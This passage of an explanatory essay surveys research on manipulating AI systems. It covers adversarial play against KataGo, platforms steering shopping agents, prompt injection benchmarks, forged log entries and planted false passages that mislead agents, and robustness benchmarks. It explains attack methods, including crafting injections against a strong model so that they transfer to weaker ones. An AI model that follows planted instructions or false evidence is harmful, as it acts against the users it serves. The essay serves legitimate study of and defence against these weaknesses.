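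Casper says the hypothesis would be false if someone showed that AI systems with general abilities at or above human level could rarely or never be built with such failure modes. This would be hard to show, because failing to find a flaw in one system is little evidence about others. Finding a flaw in a very strong system would support the hypothesis. Researchers have found one in a very strong Go program, though that program can only play Go.

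### How a worse player beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how a second program, called the adversary, found the trick with the ring of stones by training against a frozen copy of KataGo. A Go program normally improves by playing against itself. If one side finds a trick, the other side meets it in later games and learns to answer it. The frozen copy never learned, so the adversary could keep improving a trick for as long as it worked.

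The adversary planned its moves by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal program assumes that its opponent will choose moves as it would. The adversary could therefore prefer a line that a good player would refute if it predicted that KataGo would miss the refutation. The researchers trained it first against weaker versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

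An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass, and so end the game, when KataGo was far ahead by ordinary human standards but behind under the strict scoring rules that computers use. Go players were unimpressed, and a simple change to KataGo stopped the attack. The later adversary won without relying on this difference in scoring. It let KataGo surround a group of the adversary's stones and then surrounded the ring that KataGo had formed. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

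This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human, even though the adversary doesn't play Go well in general. Its strategy also worked against other leading programs that it had never trained against, which suggests that the weakness comes from something these programs share.

Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences by training a new adversary against each one.

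| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions built to show the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a different kind, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, but none withstood the new ones, most of which were variations on the ring. The defences had taught the programs to handle particular examples but not to judge rings correctly. These results come from 2024 and apply to particular networks, so the percentages may not hold for newer versions of KataGo. But if a newer version beat an old adversary, that would be weak evidence that it is safe, because some of the defended programs did the same and still lost to new attacks.

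Like the weaknesses Casper describes, KataGo's did not stop the program from becoming stronger than any human, and it remained after several attempts to remove it. But nobody put it there on purpose, and it isn't a mistaken theory of decision-making, so it falls outside his definition.

### What a copy is worth

A setter with a copy of the reasoner can practise against it and lose as many games as necessary before the one that counts. The reasoner plays that game only once and doesn't know what the setter has practised.

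Write *u*(*r*, *s*) for the reasoner's average result when it plays strategy *r* and the setter plays *s*. Ordinary tests estimate the average of *u*(*r*, *s*) over the opponents the reasoner happens to meet. A setter with a copy looks for

*the minimum of u(r, s) over every strategy s the setter could play*

A reasoner's worst result against any opponent can be very low even if its average is high. In a zero-sum game, this worst result is never above the value of the game, and it equals the value only if the reasoner has no exploitable weakness. A Nim player who starts from a winning position and follows Bouton's rule will win even against an opponent who has practised against a copy of that player.

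Suppose that one in every thousand lines of play beats the reasoner, and the setter tries lines at random. The chance of finding at least one winning line in *N* attempts is

*1 − 0.999ᴺ*

If each line of play has an independent 0.1% chance of beating the reasoner, an opponent who practises against a copy has a 63% chance of finding a winning line within 1,000 attempts and a 99.995% chance within 10,000. If the reasoner always responds to the same moves in the same way, the opponent can then repeat that line in the real game and win. An opponent without a copy who tries one line in a real game has only a 0.1% chance of winning. Someone who tested the reasoner in 100 games against opponents without a copy would have about a 90% chance of seeing no losses.

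A real opponent learns from its failures, so it needs far fewer attempts than a random search. Randomising makes the reasoner harder to exploit because a line of play that won once may not win again, but the opponent can repeat each promising line until its success rate is clear. Changing the reasoner between the practice and the game helps more, provided the new version doesn't share the weakness. A reasoner that learns after every game might lose only once to each trick, which protects it well in a long series but doesn't help if a single game decides everything.

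### When one player can simulate the other

Copies can also help the player who is copied. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move in advance. They show that this can benefit both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that the player who can simulate doesn't trust the other.

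Suppose a client is deciding whether to hire a program to manage some money. The client's result comes first in each cell.

| | Program cooperates | Program cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Client hires** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Client walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once hired, the program does better by cheating. The client can work this out and walks away, so both get nothing.

Now suppose the client can pay 0.05 to run a copy first, and hire the program only if the copy cooperates. If the client always did this, the program would always cooperate, but then checking would be a waste of money. So in equilibrium the client checks only some of the time, and the program occasionally cheats.

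If the program cheats with probability *d*, the client averages 1 − 2*d* by hiring without checking and 1 − *d* − 0.05 by checking first. These are equal when *d* is 0.05. If the client checks with probability *c*, the program averages 1 by cooperating and 2(1 − *c*) by cheating, which are equal when *c* is ½. The client therefore checks half the time and the program cheats 5% of the time. The client averages 0.9 and the program averages 1, up from zero for both.

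This outcome isn't guaranteed, because walking away is still an equilibrium. A client who is convinced that the program will cheat expects running the copy to lose 0.05 for no benefit.

The benefit also depends on what the copy reveals. In the example, the client sees what the program will do. If the program makes random choices that the client can't reproduce, the copy reveals only the probabilities. The program can then cheat just under half the time, which leaves the client barely willing to hire it. Checking would cost the client 0.05 and hiring would gain it almost nothing, so the client has no reason to check. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this kind of simulation doesn't always help both players in games of trust. It can still help if, for example, the client can choose how much money to hand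 over.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also find games in which the ability to simulate makes both players worse off. Suppose a setter and a reasoner each earn 50 pence for playing a round of matching pennies with a stake of £1, and the reasoner can decline to play. Without a copy of the reasoner to consult, each player breaks even on the coins on average and keeps the 50 pence. If the setter can pay 5 pence to see the reasoner's choice, a reasoner who anticipates this expects to lose £1 and end up 50 pence down, so it usually declines and neither player earns the 50 pence.

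In equilibrium, the reasoner plays only 5% of the time, and the setter pays for the simulation in half the rounds. On average, the reasoner earns nothing and the setter earns 2.5 pence, a twentieth of what it earned without the copy. The setter would be better off deleting the copy, as long as the reasoner could verify the deletion.

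## AI agents on platforms that steer their choices

An AI agent that shops for someone sees only the pages a platform shows it. The platform decides which products come first, which carry a badge and when the full price appears, much as a committee chair decides the order of votes. It can therefore steer the agent without predicting its choices or practising against a copy of it. The platform may also earn more from some purchases than from others, so its interests can conflict with the shopper's.

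### The same shop with and without steering

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this control affects computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a web browser by reading pages, clicking and typing. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, built nine imitations of real online marketplaces, covering short-term lodging, general retail, food delivery, groceries, second-hand goods, sneakers, freelance services, handmade goods and sports goods. Each has search, filters, detailed listings and a way to order or book. The products have invented names, so an agent can't rely on what it learned about real ones in training.

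Each request includes hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. In each task, exactly one product is the best on every preference among the products that meet every requirement, so the right choice doesn't depend on how much weight the user gives to each preference. Other products are near misses, such as a lighter laptop that is over budget.

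Every task comes in two versions. In the matched control, the marketplace doesn't steer. In the other version, it uses eight steering mechanisms to promote a random set of products that never includes the right one. The products, prices and facts are the same in both versions. Nothing on the pages is false, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it pays. The measure is

*degradation = optimal purchase rate in the matched control − optimal purchase rate with steering*

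An attempt counts as optimal only if the agent orders the right product in a variant that meets the request, so an agent that buys nothing fails. The subtraction separates agents that the platform steers from agents that can't do the task. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time in both versions has a degradation of zero.

The agent is in a better position than the judge who faced the prosecutor's test, because the judge could learn only what the test revealed, while the agent can learn everything by looking further. The platform can make the agent's mistakes more likely, but it can't force them.

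### What steering did to five models

The main experiment used 52 tasks with about 70 products each. Five models from different developers attempted every task three times in each version. They bought the right product in 78.6% of attempts in the matched control and 17.3% with steering, a drop of 61.3 percentage points. The drop for individual models ranged from 37.2 to 78.9 points.

Li and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit. A purchase that breaks a hard requirement scores zero. For any other purchase, they calculated the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved on each preference, then squared these fractions and averaged the squares. Suppose the user wants the cheapest laptop under $1,000 and the cheapest suitable one costs $600. An $800 laptop achieves half of the possible saving, so it scores ¼.

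| Model | Score in matched control | Score with steering | Attempts ending in a promoted product, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.928 | 0.599 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.970 | 0.341 | 60.9% |
| Grok 4.3, low reasoning effort | 0.914 | 0.154 | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.734 | 0.114 | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.632 | 0.107 | 52.6% |

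At these settings, the strongest agent in a steered shop scored 0.599, slightly below the 0.632 scored by the weakest agent in a neutral one. The failures also tended toward the products the shop promoted. Agents bought one of these six products in 62.8% of attempts when the shop promoted them and in 1.3% when it didn't.

Li and colleagues switched the mechanisms on one at a time in the general-retail shop to find out which ones mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made 60 attempts under each condition at low reasoning effort.

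| Mechanism | What the platform does | Optimal purchases out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 |
| Sponsored placement | Puts promoted products in labelled slots near the top | 38 |
| Preferential ranking | Lists promoted products first and pushes others down | 45 |
| Drip pricing | Shows only a base price until the product page | 50 |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects or favours add-ons and upgrades | 54 |
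| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and reference prices | 56 |
| Friction and obstruction | Makes some choices take extra steps | 57 |
| Trust signals | Adds badges and displays ratings more prominently | 58 |
| Scarcity and social proof | Shows low stock or high demand | 59 |
| All eight | | 31 |

Sponsored placement alone cut the optimal purchase rate from 100% to 63.3%, and all eight mechanisms together cut it to 51.7%. The drops from each mechanism alone add up to 105 points, more than twice the drop from all eight together, so the mechanisms must largely exploit the same weaknesses. The weakest few mechanisms each reduced the number of optimal purchases by only one to three, which could be chance.

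These figures don't estimate how often agents fail on real sites. The product a real platform favours is sometimes the right one, but in CAVEAT it never is. But the benchmark also leaves out the fake reviews and false claims of scarcity that some real sites use. It has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would resist the same steering better.

### More reasoning, then a larger catalogue

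More reasoning effort helped a lot in the general-retail shop. With all eight mechanisms on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the right product 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. Its rate of buying promoted products fell from 38.3% to 8.3%.

Li and colleagues then built five tasks with 2,112 products each, spread over 88 pages of results. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.0% of the time in the matched control, so it could handle a catalogue of that size. With steering, it never bought the right product in 50 attempts.

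| Products | Reasoning effort | Matched control | With steering | Degradation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 | Low | 100.0% | 51.7% | 48.3 |
| About 70 | High | At most 100% | 90.0% | At most 10 |
| 2,112 | High | 90.0% | 0.0% | 90.0 |

In the smaller shop, enough reasoning almost removed the problem, but in the larger one, the agent stopped on the first page in all 50 attempts and bought something acceptable. The right product is never on the first page of the default order, even in the matched control, so the agent must have looked further or re-sorted the results when nobody was steering it.

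In the larger shop, promoted products also filled the whole first page instead of a few slots, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the collapse came from the size of the catalogue and how much from heavier promotion. The 50 attempts covered only five tasks, each repeated ten times, and a rate of zero doesn't distinguish near misses from terrible purchases.

Better models usually did better. At low effort in the steered general-retail shop, the optimal purchase rate was zero for GPT-5, 11.7% for GPT-5.5 and 51.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from low to medium increased its rate to 50.0%, but at high effort the rate was 48.3%.

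### How the agents went wrong

Li and colleagues read the records of 200 randomly chosen attempts and found three recurring failures. They then tested each one in a separate experiment.

Agents often stopped searching too early. In one test, researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Agents had already been finding and rejecting the product in most attempts, so the move increased purchases mainly by changing how they treated the product, not by making it more visible.

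Stopping early is reasonable when the first page is a fair sample. If a page showed 24 products drawn at random from all 2,112, the best of them would on average be about the 85th best overall, in the top 4%. A platform that chooses the 24 itself could show only poor ones. CAVEAT leaves out the right product but otherwise picks its promoted products without regard to quality, so a real platform could make the first page worse than CAVEAT does.

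Agents also adopted priorities that the user had never stated. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only which one came first in the request. The agent bought the inspected product that best met the first preference in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It wrote that the user wanted to prioritise the preference mentioned first.

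A human assistant might read the same meaning into the word order. The priority matters in these tasks only because the search stopped early. The right product is best on both criteria, so an agent that found it would face no trade-off. Still, the experiment shows that a small cue can settle a trade-off the user left open, and a platform controls many such cues.

The third failure was committing to a choice before establishing the facts. In 23 attempts, an agent found the right product and then rejected it because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged something, most often by confusing the list price with the price the user would pay. Drip pricing makes this mistake easy. If a user needs extra memory, one laptop might be listed at $700 but cost $950 with the memory, while another is listed at $850 with the memory included. An agent that compares the listed prices will choose the more expensive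 one. When drip pricing was the only mechanism, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model in the same series, chose the drip-priced product over the right one in 35 of 60 attempts.

### A procedure for searching and checking

The researchers turned this diagnosis into a two-part procedure. Before browsing, the agent writes down the user's requirements, preferences and any stated priorities, and this list stays fixed. Before buying, it can call a checking tool. The tool prompts the agent to show from the page that it has covered every option, to submit every candidate that no other product beats outright, and to resolve any missing fact that could change the choice. The agent gets no hidden information about the products or which ones the platform favours.

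In the large catalogue, GPT-5.6 Sol used each version in 15 attempts at high effort:

| What the agent had | Optimal purchases |
|---|---|
| Written advice to search widely and check | 13.3% (2 of 15) |
| The fixed list only | 6.7% (1 of 15) |
| The checking tool only | 66.7% (10 of 15) |
| The full procedure | 80.0% (12 of 15) |

The written advice contained much the same guidance as the procedure. In the smaller general-retail shop, agents given the advice took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary attempt, and those given the full procedure took 2.6 times as long. Extra time and good advice therefore explain only a small part of the improvement. The records show that some agents searched more widely simply because they had a tool that would later prompt them to report what they had covered.

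The procedure helped a weaker model much less. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model small enough to suit private use, made no optimal purchases in 48 attempts without the procedure and two with it. To follow the procedure over many pages, the agent has to call the tool correctly, issue valid browser commands and recover from its own mistakes. Li and colleagues trained the model on examples of these skills and on corrections to its mistakes, and its successes rose to 11 out of 48. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the tasks were too hard for the model even in a neutral shop.

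The results suggest that the stronger model's problem was more how it used its ability than the ability itself. The matched control shows that it could search a large catalogue, and the procedure restored most of that performance without making the model more capable. More reasoning about the 24 products on the first page can't reveal the other 2,088. The agent has to question whether the page is a fair sample, and it did that far more often when it had to account for its search.

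The procedure has been tested only on a platform that doesn't adapt to it. It has the agent quote the total number of results or go through every numbered page, so a platform could make it harder to use by hiding the total and replacing numbered pages with endless scrolling. KataGo's defences worked against old attacks but then failed against new ones. Li and colleagues list platforms that adapt to agents among the topics for future study.

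### When more reasoning made agents easier to manipulate

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the idea that reasoning helps. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks that each contained a "dark pattern", an interface designed to trick the user, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra. On the 600 tasks with generated pages, the patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent, and on people 31% of the time. On copies of these pages without the patterns, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks.

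When the researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), the patterns worked 71.2% of the time, up from 37.6%. More reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3. The patterns also worked more often on the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL (73.7%) than on the smallest (38.5%).

In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it disappeared. Gemini dismissed the message as ordinary marketing when it used little reasoning. When it reasoned more, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a possible sign that the product was good, and bought the air fryer.

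Part of the increase may have occurred because Gemini got lost less often with more reasoning, since an agent that gets lost before checkout can't buy the extra. With the small reasoning limit, it completed only 16.4% of the tasks, and in at least 46% of attempts it neither finished nor fell for the trick. With the large limit, that share could have been as low as 2%. The newer models in CAVEAT usually completed the same purchases when they weren't being steered, so they give a cleaner test of whether reasoning helps. But the air fryer example shows how extra reasoning can backfire when an agent treats a sales message as evidence.

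### The advantage of the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation of a market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or contractor, messages some of the businesses, receives offers from their agents and pays for one. The customer's gain is the value of the purchase minus its price, and a purchase has value only if it includes everything the customer asked for.

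When the simulation gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

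The order in which offers arrived mattered even more. Agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely took the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. In the least biased result, GPT-4.1 chose a contractor and accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The same model showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so testing an agent for one kind of order effect doesn't rule out another.

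Customers lose nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these rates alone don't show how much customers are harmed. They are harmed when the fastest business isn't the best one. Businesses would then gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell, and a platform that relays the messages could favour a business by delivering its offer first.

The agents in Magentic Marketplace ran on models from 2024 and 2025, but related biases also appear in later work. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first option they saw in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the products. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that a platform could exploit such a bias without knowing it exists. If sellers who pay for a high position get more sales because agents favour it, a ranking system that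 learns from revenue will keep selling those positions.

Training can change how an agent treats a first offer. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a selling agent faces three buyers who all open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained agent pursues the highest bidder, who can pay at most $25.40, and never talks to the others. A trained agent first asks all three for the list price of $34.99 and watches how they respond. One of the buyers the untrained agent ignored could have paid $40.11.

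### Bargaining under neutral rules

If a platform doesn't steer agents' choices, a better model should get better deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without further help. The company ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

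For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, each about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The experiment was small, and Anthropic was testing its own models on its own staff. The price comparison also covers only completed deals, so it could overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

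In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. For each pairing of models they examined, they compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bought from itself. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 received 6.9% to 14.1% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to itself.

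In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable GPT-5.2 sometimes got a smaller share of the gains as a buyer than smaller OpenAI models did, because it agreed to more balanced deals. Such deals may suit a user who wants a good relationship with a supplier, but not one who only wants the lowest price.

The rules in these experiments were also less neutral than they look. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Changing the selling model affected the discount much more than changing the buying model did. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models got more out of their deals as sellers than as buyers, though they closed slightly fewer. Because the same models played both roles, this advantage comes from the role.

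## False evidence planted in an agent's sources and training data

The platforms in CAVEAT steered shopping agents without putting anything false on a page, but other opponents plant false evidence. A seller can post fake reviews, and an intruder can forge an entry in a log that a security agent will read. Such an opponent controls part of what the agent reads, but not its program, its tools or the user's request.

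### Planted instructions and planted evidence

In a prompt injection, the opponent hides an instruction in text that the agent reads during another task. For example, an email that an agent is summarising might contain an instruction to open a link. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text. Labels mark which part is which, but the model can still follow an instruction in the email.

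Planted evidence can change what an agent does without containing an instruction. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged log entry that records a security problem as already fixed. An agent that believes the entry may stop investigating. A filter that removes instructions from what the agent reads would leave the entry in place.

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in connecting language models to search engines and databases. Developers do this so that the models rely on outside sources instead of inventing facts, but the more an agent defers to its sources, the more an opponent can gain by corrupting them.

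### How far to trust a page that may be false

The prosecutor in the Bayesian persuasion example had to report his results honestly, so the judge could trust them. An agent reading the web also has to estimate the chance that an opponent wrote the page.

Suppose the agent thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and then finds a page that calls it false. Honest pages are right 95% of the time, and a planted page calls the claim false whatever the truth. If the page is planted with probability *c*, Bayes' rule gives

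*probability that the claim is false = (0.95 + 0.05c) / (1 + c)*

An agent that ignores the danger and sets *c* to zero will be 95% sure that the claim is false. With *c* at 10%, it should be 87% sure, and with *c* at 50%, only 65%.

Agreement between pages is weaker evidence than it seems if one opponent could have planted them all. Suppose three pages all call a claim false. If each has a separate 10% chance of being planted, the agent can be 99.7% sure that the claim is false. If instead there is a 10% chance that one opponent planted all three, the agent can be only 90% sure, and adding more pages that the same opponent might have planted can never raise this above 91%. The agent would learn more from one source that the opponent can't tamper with than from these extra pages.

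### Redirecting web agents

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection attacks on copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up a calendar event, with 35 types of injected message. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link.

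| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The attacks succeeded in 25% of 3,780 attempts. The two models that did best at the ordinary tasks were among the hardest to redirect. LLaMA's low attack success rate is less reassuring, because a model that fails most tasks without interference may also fail to do what the attacker wants. Developers have since released stronger models, so the percentages are out of date.

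Planted buttons worked more than three times as often as planted links, and wording the message to fit the user's task raised the success rate by up to nearly six times.

Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Some of that gap exists because so many more attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1 than on the others that its figure could not have gone much above 50%. But 82.5% is still about three times the average attack success rate on the five models other than GPT-5, which was 27%. An opponent can therefore develop attacks against the strongest available model and expect most of them to work on weaker ones, without having a copy of the agent it wants to redirect.

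### False facts and dead ends

Zhan and colleagues tested two ways of misleading an agent with evidence alone. In the first, agents retrieved ten passages and judged whether a claim was true. The researchers replaced some of the passages with false ones and counted wrong verdicts, excluding cases where the agent declined to answer.

| False passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
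| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

The first false passage did more damage than the next four together. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents more often (54.8%) than formal ones full of citations (42.4%) or informal rumours (36.9%).

Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident. The reported rates work out to only about ten errors versus five across all the models, so this finding needs a larger test.

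In the second experiment, agents followed citations through a collection of 9,878 real papers, to which the researchers had added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. Each agent had only ten tool calls, and it could waste them by following these citations, even if it believed nothing in the fake papers.

The researchers ran both tests first on models from 2024 and then on five newer ones:

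| Model | Wrong verdicts with five false passages | Runs that entered the loop | Share of steps spent on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

The newer models gave fewer wrong verdicts, averaging 42.5% compared with 58.4% for the older group. Zhan and colleagues describe the rate of entering loops as essentially unchanged at 72.7%. That is right if we exclude Llama-3, an older model that entered loops only 5.6% of the time. Llama-3 rarely used its tools. It properly followed the references in only eight of 450 runs, and it entered the loop in seven of those. The newer models did leave the loops sooner, spending 36% of their steps on fake papers, down from about 54%.

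Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false facts and avoiding dead ends are independent abilities, and that agents good at one are often worse at the other. They infer independence from a statistical model that, when fitted to one kind of attack, predicted success at the other barely better than chance. The comparison between agents is less clear, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best on both tests, and in the older group, excluding Llama-3, one model was best on both and another was worst on both. Qwen3.5 is the clearest case for separating the two abilities, since it was average at judging claims but entered almost every loop.

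Other experiments also show that an opponent may need very little material. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that search for sources and write a report. A single misleading document raised the average rate at which they adopted its false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Neither adding more documents nor changing the document's place in the search results made a consistent difference. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) found that one plausible false source greatly reduced accuracy, even when the agent could reach correct evidence. That experiment put the false source only at the top of the results, so it doesn't show whether a lower position would have worked.

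Planted documents can mislead an agent even when they are accurate. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question. For example, an agent trying to find out when a bridge opened might find a correct page about the bridge next to it. The agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3.

### Traps in security puzzles

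AgentLSD uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a hidden security flaw in a website to recover a secret string, the flag. Golinelli and colleagues built 11 new puzzles so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Six models recovered the flag in 41% of 330 attempts, and no model solved every puzzle.

The researchers then added traps to the puzzles and kept each original as a control, with the same flaw, solution and method of checking the flag. Some traps pointed to a fake administrator page or a tempting file, and others confirmed a wrong answer or suggested pointless work. The researchers tested three models on all 14 traps. They tested GPT-5 on only the five that had lowered the other models' performance most, because it was expensive to run. The published results cover the five puzzles that the models solved most often without traps.

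Agents that recovered the flag despite a trap typically took about 20 more turns and used 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Successful attempts without traps usually took 10 to 30 turns, so a trap could easily double the number of turns. These figures leave out failed attempts, which generally took many more turns and tokens.

The traps' effect on success varied by model and type of trap. Gemma-4 31B kept almost all of its successes. GPT-OSS 120B typically lost half to two thirds of them when a trap offered a false goal or something tempting to explore, and GPT-5 also lost some. Traps that suggested extra work barely changed success rates.

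False confirmations did less damage than false goals, possibly in part because agents could submit a flag to a checking service, learn that it was wrong and carry on. An agent reading a forged log entry in a real investigation has no such service, so the experiment may underestimate the harm false confirmations can do. However, real agents may be instructed to distrust what they read, and these agents were not.

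### Whether capability protects

The drop in percentage points between the matched control and the manipulated version can make weak agents look robust, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has only five points to lose. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, therefore use relative degradation:

*relative degradation = 100 × (C − P) / C*

*C* is the agent's score on the original tasks and *P* its score on the altered ones. An agent that falls from 80% to 70% loses 12.5% of its score, while one that falls from 20% to 10% loses half.

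Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long tasks across several software applications. The researchers altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the descriptions of the agent's tools by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors. The models lost an average of 21.8% of their score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon.

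To see whether stronger models lost less, the researchers used a rank correlation. It compares the order of the models by general capability with their order by robustness. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

*ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))*

The result, ρ, is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. Xu and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. Applying the formula to their published scores gives about 0.31 for APEX-Agents and 0.37 for Toolathlon. With only ten models, ρ would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

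Stronger models tended to lose less, but the pattern could be chance. Two DeepSeek models one point apart on the capability index lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each model attempted each original task only once, and a single Toolathlon task accounts for four percentage points.

The weaker of the two DeepSeek models failed 30 altered tasks across both collections after succeeding at the originals. In 27 of these cases its written reasoning showed no doubt, and it never mentioned that its inputs might have been altered. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description did more harm than removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so it is harder to notice than a missing one.

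Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning in *AgentNoiseBench*, which adds faults to users' messages and tools' outputs. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. They conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. Reasoning models sometimes built an elaborate explanation around an error instead of discarding it.

Their results are more favourable to reasoning in τ²-bench, a group of tasks in which an agent uses tools to serve a customer. When the tools were faulty, six of the eight models lost a smaller fraction of their score with reasoning than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 32% without reasoning (from 0.71 to 0.48) and 22% with it (from 0.73 to 0.57). In the search tasks, most of the differences were too small to mean much.

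Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, tested agents on 236 phone tasks with interruptions such as pop-ups, frozen screens and taps that landed in the wrong place. Four models came in versions with and without reasoning:

| Model | Points lost without reasoning | Points lost with reasoning | Relative loss without reasoning | Relative loss with reasoning |
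|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8.9 | 8.8 | 16.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.8 | 6.1 | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 4.3 | 4.4 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 8.5% | 10.2% |

Overall, reasoning made little difference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it looks slightly harmful in percentage points and slightly helpful in relative terms. People who tried the same tasks scored 93.4% with the interruptions and 94.1% without them, so the tasks remained easy for someone who noticed what had gone wrong.

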